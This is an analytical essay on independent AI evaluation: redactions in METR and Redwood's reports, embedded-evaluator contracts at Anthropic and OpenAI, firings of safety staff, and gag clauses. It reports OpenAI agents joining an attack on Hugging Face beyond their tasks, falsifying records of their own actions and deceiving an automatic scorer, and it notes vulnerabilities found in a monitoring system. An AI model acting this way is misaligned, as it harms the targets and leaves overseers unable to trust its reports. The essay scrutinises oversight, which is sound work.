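OpenAI had much the same right to redact in the Hugging Face case. It could remove anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the engagement. Citing intellectual property, it limited the verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. The agents' exact words are the best evidence available of their motives, so readers must trust that the paraphrases convey the original tone and meaning. OpenAI also removed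 some context about how the internal model had been trained and used. The investigators marked this gap, which is closely related to the question of where the behaviour came from, which they had agreed not to examine.

They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. These edits are harder to assess than redactions marked with bracketed notes, because readers can't see where an adjective was softened or a finding was moved to a later page. METR disclosed that it had made such changes but did not publish the earlier wording with the final version, so outsiders can't judge whether the changes made the report more accurate or just gentler.

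The monitoring review was the least open. METR and Redwood agreed beforehand to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted from it. In October, OpenAI told Reuters, whose article appeared in The Indian Express, that its standard practice is to redact confidential information but let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The agreement for the monitoring review, which had begun in July, did not let the evaluators disclose this.

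A full account of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help anyone trying to get around it, which is a good reason to keep many details of such a review private. It isn't a reason to conceal that a company removed something important. The evaluators said they had not intended the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relayed a CNBC report. They expected future evaluations to be more open. They published the summary shortly before the new contracts of November 2026.

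### METR's account of its own compromises

METR wrote in the Frontier Risk Report that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the project's design and smaller decisions. Its examples included the silent exit and setting "a relatively high bar" for which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

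Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary good practice, but METR mentioned doing so only with unflattering claims. Suppose a draft contains five marginal claims that flatter a company and five that are unflattering. Cutting only the unflattering ones would make the report too kind to the company, even if every remaining sentence were true. METR did not describe how it treated weak claims in the companies' favour, so it may have cut those just as readily.

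Its reluctance to compare companies has a clearer drawback. A customer or regulator could pressure one developer after learning that its monitoring was worse than its rivals'. A finding about four companies together is much harder to act on. But a ranking would have given the company likely to come last an obvious reason to use its option to leave silently.

In the Hugging Face report, METR repeated the point about relationships and added that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. The investigators wrote that this worry affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. An evaluator that didn't care about its own future access could have the same worry, because the public would also lose if developers stopped inviting outsiders in. Redwood's involvement therefore doesn't remove the problem, even though Shlegeris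 has said that Redwood could survive without official relationships with developers.

METR wrote in both reports that it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations. One Substack reader of the Frontier Risk Report thought the footnote with these admissions might be the most important part of the document, because it showed that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The footnote is also a reason to trust METR somewhat more, since few readers would have discovered the high bar for contesting redactions if METR had not told them.

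### Whether the reports were independent

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call the Hugging Face report independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and, if the company disliked the result, could refuse future access, stop providing free tokens or invite nobody next time. The commenter added that OpenAI still got the good publicity of an outside investigation. They praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms. They proposed that OpenAI give a neutral party the kind of access that American crash investigators have, or that legislators consider requiring companies to submit to an investigation after a sufficiently serious incident.

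Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, made a similar point in The Indian Express about evaluators in general. She said that without agreed standards, companies could use their control of access to influence what evaluators report.

Despite that leverage, the published reports contain quite a lot that a company would mind. The Hugging Face report disclosed that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack that they recognised as outside their assigned tasks. Some had learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, and the investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. The report also showed that OpenAI's first selection of data was inadequate. The Frontier Risk Report's main conclusion did not flatter any of its four participants either. After the Hugging Face report, which OpenAI had helped to edit,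 METR's president, Chris Painter, also submitted written testimony about the incident to the US Senate, according to METR's *Updates*.

This evidence is limited because OpenAI had already acknowledged the attack and discussed it at Black Hat, and a company has less to lose by letting others publish embarrassing facts once the basic story is public. The public also sees only what remained after redaction. If OpenAI had removed a damaging detail that METR judged unimportant, the report would look just as frank.

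Unflattering findings in these reports are easier to trust than reassuring ones, because the evaluators were under pressure to be reassuring. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary on Redwood's website, reported one of the more reassuring findings. A search through the transcripts suggested that the agents were only rarely motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer. This may well be right, but it deserves more caution than the count of agents that joined the attack. The investigators relied heavily on an AI model that tended to be charitable to the agents, they had limited time to check the model's work, and they let OpenAI comment on the emphasis.

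The monitoring review is the best evidence that work of this kind can change what a company does. OpenAI received the 61-page private report and told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. It also said publicly that the findings had helped it strengthen those safeguards. Because the weaknesses were new, the evaluators probably deserve some of the credit, although OpenAI was already expanding the system while they tested it.

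METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times, and made that clear when they relayed OpenAI's statement. The statement covered only weaknesses that affected production safeguards, so it is unclear whether OpenAI fixed any others. A second visit to retest the system would settle much of this. Without one, the public has only OpenAI's word for the fixes.

OpenAI and Anthropic also kept giving METR access after it published unwelcome conclusions. METR's Frontier Risk Report came out in May, and it went on to publish pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. But the companies had agreed to these publications beforehand, and nobody knows how they would treat an evaluator that published something they had tried to stop. METR's continued access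 is also weak evidence about how the people who arranged it were treated, as OpenAI has fired staff who dealt with METR.

### How METR pays for its work

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, in line with its standard policy. It did accept free credits for using OpenAI's models through the company's API, and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. METR used the credits to analyse OpenAI's data, so they were more like borrowed research equipment than a fee. Without them, though, METR would have had to pay for the analysis itself or do less of it.

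METR's money comes mainly from donors outside the industry. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, gave METR its first institutional-scale funding. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that funding along with support for parallel work at the research institute RAND. Other donors that METR names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Among government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute is a donor, and the European AI Office pays for technical assistance under a contract that supplies a small part of METR's income.

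METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI companies' staff. In an appeal for funds that appears to date from 2025, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR would accept gifts from individual employees of AI developers, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, she listed these donations and the free use of models as examples of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". By November 2026, METR no longer accepted any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. METR's *Why donate?* also states this rule, in wording that does not mention former employees or foundations that own shares in a developer.

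The same appeal described a less obvious way METR depends on AI companies, whose pay affects its budget even though they don't contribute to it. To assess a developer's increasingly complicated safety arguments, METR needs people who understand how the developer trains its models. Many of them could work for a developer instead, where pay has been rising very fast. Barnes wrote that having to compete for them limited how quickly METR could grow.

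METR is probably limited more by access than by money now. The credits OpenAI gave it for the Hugging Face investigation come to less than 0.6% of the roughly $71 million in new commitments that METR announced in August 2026, so METR could have bought that much computing itself. The total value of companies' help is larger, because several give METR free access for research outside particular evaluations. For the investigation, OpenAI also provided over a thousand unredacted transcripts, higher usage limits and conversations with the staff investigating the attack. None of these are for sale, and OpenAI could have withheld any of them.

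## Embedded evaluators: the 2026 dispute over publishing and staff contact

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators this kind of access routinely. The companies and evaluators spent that autumn negotiating what the promise meant, especially who would decide what evaluators published and which employees they could talk to.

### The September promises

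On 12 September, soon after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew attention to the dangers of AI, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les*. He committed Anthropic to hosting them whatever its rivals did, and wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day, and within days OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Charnock and colleagues noted that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

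"Employee-like" is a vague standard, because AI companies don't show every employee everything. Charnock and colleagues proposed a more exact standard, under which evaluators would see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. OpenAI's fuller statement that month was more cautious than Altman's promise. OpenAI wanted labs and assessors to agree on scope and access before any testing, and wanted labs to be able to protect sensitive information while assessors controlled their findings. A company could meet OpenAI's terms and still let evaluators see very little.

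Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. They also wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the lab they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter suited people who were about to negotiate with these companies in private, because no single evaluator had to make the demands alone.

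In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which listed independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it did not specify how the evaluations should work, The Indian Express reported.

State law didn't fill the gap either. In September, California passed a framework that lets the state certify verification organisations that show expertise and independence, but no developer has to hire one, as Kalkar and colleagues explained. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Until a similar law passes, evaluators have to get their terms from the companies they evaluate.

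### Negotiating control of the text

The companies were used to having a say over such reports. METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the post. In September, Anthropic had less control over METR's summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation. It could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

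Two people told Reuters anonymously that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges, in an article carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about the labs' past dealings with evaluators, said that judging a model's risk can require information that a lab considers crucial intellectual property.

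Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It had told its existing evaluators that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

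Neither reply flatly contradicts the anonymous accounts. A company that gives up approval of the full text can keep a strong right to remove parts of it, and Anthropic conceded that it wanted approval over some evaluators. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. That is a normal term for a technology supplier, but it gives the company a great deal of control if nearly everything the evaluator learns is confidential.

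By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had moved on, according to one person familiar with them. Reuters published its story the following week, so the article can't have caused the change, although the company may have known that reporters were asking questions. Amodei's pledge and the evaluators' letter were both public by then, and either would have made a demand for strict control embarrassing to defend. The evaluators were also pressing their case in private, and nobody outside the talks can say how much each of these contributed.

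### Anthropic's agreements with METR and others

On 14 October METR published a proposal asking developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that met much of this. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

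Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. This is a clear improvement on METR's spring review of four companies, in which METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions.

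Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. So an employee can assume that talking to METR is allowed unless the subject falls into a forbidden category. This default is an important point of comparison with OpenAI's later rules.

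METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

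Anthropic has said that a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. Its lowest tier falls short of that standard because SecureBio isn't free to publish. Anthropic has a reasonable case for a trial period, since a new evaluator may misunderstand an unfamiliar system or mishandle a secret. But Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review, so SecureBio has more reason than METR to be polite about the company.

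Faculty's commercial ties to Anthropic raise a different concern. In September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide.

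That arrangement seems hard to reconcile with the evaluators' condition about other commercial business. Accenture can easily afford to lose an evaluation contract, so it depends less on Anthropic's fees than a small nonprofit would. The joint business group is the bigger problem, because Accenture earns money when clients trust Anthropic's models, and a damning report from Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

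METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), what appears to be the same report worried people in the field about how close companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI. A company has little reason to welcome such a finding while politicians are discussing whether to slow it down. But rapid progress can impress investors, so the report is an imperfect test of whether METR can publish something that only hurts Anthropic.

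### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, while outside evaluators were still negotiating with the company. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had coined "pacing", the term that more than a thousand AI company employees used in a July letter calling for a slowdown.

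The three said that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. According to NPR's report, carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni was told in the exit call that OpenAI had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that OpenAI blamed how Korbak communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In Wang's case, OpenAI cited access to an executive's email. Wang replied that she had once needed the inbox for work and then couldn't get the IT department to remove her access.

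OpenAI said that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI said staff received the memo before the three went public.

The two accounts may overlap. If Korbak told METR something that OpenAI considered secret, OpenAI could call this mishandling information and Korbak could call it doing the job of a point of contact. Deciding between them would require knowing what Korbak said, what the rules allowed and whether OpenAI had fired other people for similar breaches, which neither side published. Wang's account suggests that contact with evaluators was not the only issue, but it does not show whether OpenAI would have fired a less outspoken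 employee over the inbox.

METR was the outside party most likely to know what Balesni and Korbak had shared, and it declined to comment. It had an interest in staying silent, because it wanted more access from OpenAI and publicly defending the two might have put that access at risk. But METR also had confidentiality duties, and organisations often refuse to discuss another employer's personnel decisions. It also may not have known enough to help.

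In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and those elsewhere. The research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations in the memo. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR.

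### The November contracts

The other three were Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI gave each a different task.

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed on a second review of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

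Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's post-training alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Zvi, who quoted the agreements at length, thought this looked a lot like contract work. Zvi also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but its job is to help OpenAI's researchers, which is not really the same as reviewing OpenAI.

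Apollo's team will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides plan about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results affect decisions to release a model. Charnock and colleagues recommended continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because an evaluator who has left can't check whether a company's fixes worked.

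Apollo can see relevant code, training data and records of training runs, and can query intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reported that follow-up questions on confidential matters also go through OpenAI.

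Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce has less freedom, since it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

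The Apollo contract is much more open than the terms of the summer monitoring review, which barred METR and Redwood from independently disclosing redactions, but it is narrower than Anthropic's agreement with METR.

| | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI and Apollo, November |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion by models |
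| Staff contact | Staff encouraged to share information as with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Permitted redactions | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, including supporting evidence |
| Comment on redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions |

The difference in the last row matters because an evaluator who can say that a company had no good reason for a redaction can embarrass it. If the evaluator can only say that readers now have less evidence, readers have to guess whether the secrecy was reasonable. Apollo can still publish a conclusion after losing the evidence for it, and the result would be what Shlegeris calls evidence-laundering.

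### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Few of the critics thought the contracts amounted to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. Balesni recalled that during his last week at OpenAI, he saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given what Altman had promised, and wrote that nobody had a good answer.

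Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve each member of the research teams, and could set different terms for each assessor. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations. Different terms are reasonable when the tasks differ, but they make it harder for evaluators to bargain together. If all four evaluators had insisted on the publication rights METR had won at Anthropic, OpenAI would have had to accept them or find others.

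OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said it was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI may well have met those commitments, since the accord required so little.

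A narrow review can still be good. In the summer, METR and Redwood looked only at OpenAI's monitoring and found weaknesses that the company then patched. Nathan Calvin considered METR's new task extremely narrow but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step, and Apollo called its pilot a first step towards broader rights. The bigger omission, which Zvi pointed out, is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had given such checks as a main reason for embedding evaluators.

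Altman's promise has nonetheless been useful to OpenAI's critics. Before September they could only argue that evaluators ought to have more access, but since then they have been able to demand that OpenAI keep the promise, as Balesni did inside the company and Korbak did after leaving. This didn't secure employee-like access by November, and it isn't clear that the contracts would have been worse without the promise.

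### Secrecy and the fear of talking

AI companies have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic withholds details of its model architecture because an evaluator may work for several competitors, though the company says it tries to share them when the need is great enough. Companies also have legal reasons for caution. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An engineer's offhand remark in a published report could become evidence in such a case, even if the engineer was wrong.

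But a company can protect most of its secrets without restricting what evaluators conclude or whom they talk to. The Straits Times reported that during the summer monitoring review, OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators, who worked on OpenAI's devices and never took them off the premises. METR's team at Anthropic keeps its work from METR colleagues, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before they join a competitor. These measures directly address the risk of leaks to rivals. However, an employee is unlikely to confide in an evaluator who is constantly accompanied by a manager's representative.

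The rule on employee statements is harder to judge. Suppose three engineers tell Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a weekend, and the logs Apollo can see don't cover that weekend. Apollo can't publish the claim unless OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so, but readers may not learn what the dispute was about. The rule would keep false rumours out of the report, but also true accounts that OpenAI preferred not to confirm. A fairer version might let Apollo publish what several employees had independently told it, labelled as unconfirmed, with OpenAI's response beside it.

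The approved list could do more damage, and the damage would be harder to see, because Apollo can report a redaction or a refused attestation but not a conversation that never took place. An engineer who isn't on the list and has noticed something wrong can write to Apollo, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before they can discuss it properly. The engineer also knows that OpenAI fired two people who had worked with outside investigators. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, it has not explained publicly what they did, so the engineer can't tell which conversations are safe and has an obvious reason to say nothing.

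How often this happens is unknown. The three former employees said their firings had frightened colleagues, but they were in a dispute with OpenAI, and the people best able to confirm their claim would be taking a risk by doing so. OpenAI could reduce the fear fairly easily by publishing a list of what employees may tell evaluators and allowing the private interviews METR has asked for, while keeping its rules against revealing trade secrets. Apollo could also record in its two reports how many employees it asked to see and how many of them OpenAI refused to let it see.

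## Contracts that bar former staff from criticism: OpenAI and Google DeepMind

An engineer who is afraid to talk to an outside evaluator can resign and speak afterwards, unless a contract forbids it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had contracts that barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. OpenAI's became public in May 2024 and Google DeepMind's in October 2026. In each case somebody had already objected privately, and outsiders can rarely see the same complaint made both privately and publicly.

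### Secrets and criticism

A non-disparagement clause covers criticism that a confidentiality agreement allows. A former engineer who reveals that an unreleased model failed a safety test breaks a confidentiality agreement, even if the engineer praises how the company handled the failure. If the engineer instead says that the company should not sell AI to armies, and those sales are already public knowledge, only a non-disparagement clause would forbid the statement. Truth is a defence against a defamation claim but generally not against a claim under a non-disparagement clause, because the company would be suing over a broken promise.

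Non-disparagement clauses are common in severance deals and can be fairly harmless. A manager leaving on bad terms may accept money to stay quiet and may want the same promise from the company. Kelsey Piper first reported OpenAI's harsher terms in Vox, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted the story's central passage on a blog. The exit papers banned criticism for life and treated even acknowledging the agreement as a breach. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

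Vested equity is pay that an employee has already earned by staying for an agreed time, so OpenAI was asking leavers to stay silent in order to keep what they already had. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, two months before any of his equity was due to vest, so he faced no such choice. Because OpenAI's agreement also banned leavers from mentioning it, outsiders who noticed that former staff said little about the company could not tell whether they had no complaints or were contractually barred from voicing them.

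Google DeepMind's clause was part of its British employment paperwork and was not tied to equity. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, published the wording from a confidentiality agreement signed in 2024. Kirsch wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Some reporting understandably calls the document an NDA, but that label suggests it only restricts sharing confidential information, when it also bans criticism.

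OpenAI staff saw the clause barring criticism when they were leaving and had a specific reason to read it. Several of Google DeepMind's British employees seem to have learned of theirs only after a former colleague talked about it on the news.

### What private objections achieved

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He refused to sign the exit papers, expecting to lose his equity as a result. He estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and The New York Times later valued it at roughly $1.7 million. Refusing left him free to criticise the company, but he still had to keep its secrets.

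Others tried to negotiate. Piper's second Vox article, based on leaked documents, described people who had seven days to sign and asked for more time. One former employee declined the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel the employee's equity and said instead that it could block its sale. This conceded less than it seems, because staff could normally sell only in sales that OpenAI organised.

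Private pressure may have achieved more than this. After the first Vox article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had already been revising its standard exit papers for about a month, which would mean the work began around the time Kokotajlo left. If Altman was right, somebody's private objection had probably begun to have an effect before the public knew of the problem. But nobody outside OpenAI could see the revision under way, and it had not yet released the people who had signed the old papers from their terms.

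At Google DeepMind, Kirsch raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026. By Kirsch's account, nothing changed. This is weaker evidence of indifference than a flat refusal would have been, because a large company may need more than a few weeks to rewrite a contract used across a country. Of everything in the two episodes, it still comes closest to a clean test of private criticism, because a named employee objected to a specific clause through an official procedure and saw no visible result before going public.

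Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who also resigned that October, objected more to Google's work for the American military than to the clause. Liguori also objected to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Their colleagues had been raising the military work internally for months. More than 600 staff signed a letter in April asking Google to refuse classified work, but Google made the deal anyway. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the letter openly.

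When Liguori returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she first wrote to her immediate team, which looked for beneficial uses of AI, and asked to discuss Project Nimbus at a meeting. A senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal.

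Alex Turner, a safety researcher, took a more conciliatory approach. He wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could have used in a military agreement. He hoped an influential senior colleague would threaten to leave over an unethical deal, but the colleague did not champion the proposal. Turner then messaged Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, who sent him to two senior policy staff. According to turntrout's *why i left google deepmind*, they did not address the proposal until Google had signed. Turner resigned in June.

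This is one side's account, and management may have read the proposal and disagreed with it. Even a private channel that works perfectly will disappoint people whose advice is rejected. But Turner had offered a detailed compromise to the right people while the decision was still open, which is about as much as anyone could ask of an internal critic. *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, in the Financial Express, reports that senior managers had also assured Turner that Google would not sign such a deal.

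### What changed after publicity

Vox published its first article on 17 May 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so even if people refused to sign. He called the provision a mistake, said he was embarrassed by it and denied having known about it. Piper's follow-up on 22 May reported that Altman's signature was on company documents containing the provision. The signature made his denial harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the provision.

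On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees to confirm that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement obligations, unless those obligations were mutual. Kokotajlo therefore kept the equity he had been prepared to lose.

On 21 October 2026 Liguori told the BBC about Google's clause and Kirsch posted its text. British staff checked their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion, some of them posting an emoji that read "1984". Nine days later, on 30 October, an executive replied in that discussion that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left, according to NDTV, which relayed The Washington Post's reporting. On 3 November a spokesperson added that Google had "recently" changed its terms for new hires so that the ban on disparagement ended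 with their employment.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a critic risked | Vested equity and a lawsuit | A lawsuit |
| Known result of private objection | A different threat for one leaver; a revision that Altman said had begun | None by the time Kirsch published |
| From publicity to first assurance on enforcement | One day | Nine days |
| Form of the concession | Written release of former staff | Internal promise not to enforce |
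| What stayed in place | Mutual clauses, duties of confidentiality | Existing contracts, the ban on new hires while employed |

The timing strongly suggests that publicity caused OpenAI's release and Google's promise. The case is weaker for Google's new terms, because "recently" could mean before 21 October. Google may have changed them in response to Kirsch's disclosure, for unrelated reasons, or after the BBC interview. The date of the first new contract would help settle this.

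OpenAI also conceded more than Google. It gave people a written release, which changed what they had agreed to. Google said it would not use the clause but left it in existing contracts, although the staff who spoke to The Washington Post wanted it removed. This is likely partly because OpenAI had threatened to take people's pay, which was easy for the public to understand and hard for the company to justify. OpenAI also had to recruit from a small group of researchers who were reading the same articles. It was already under scrutiny because two of its most prominent safety leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left that week.

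Neither concession was a large one. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's equity under the clause, and Google gave up the option of suing former engineers, though such lawsuits would have been terrible publicity anyway. On the military contracts, Google told the BBC only that it reviews such work against its acceptable use policies and AI principles. The episodes are therefore good evidence that publicity can make a company quickly drop an embarrassing contract term, but much weaker evidence that it can change a decision worth a lot of money.

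This comparison may also leave out earlier private successes. If someone had quietly persuaded OpenAI in 2023 to delete the clause from their exit papers, the remaining terms might well have barred them from saying so.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and Anthropic's agreements

Several former OpenAI employees who had been freed from the clause signed an open letter asking for rules that would apply to every developer. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, had thirteen signatories, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

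Under the letter's principles, staff would have to raise concerns internally before going public only if they would be revealing confidential information, though people often summarise the letter as applying this rule to all complaints. Its first principle is that a company would neither make nor enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay. A former employee who thinks a developer is reckless could therefore say so publicly at once, as long as this revealed nothing confidential.

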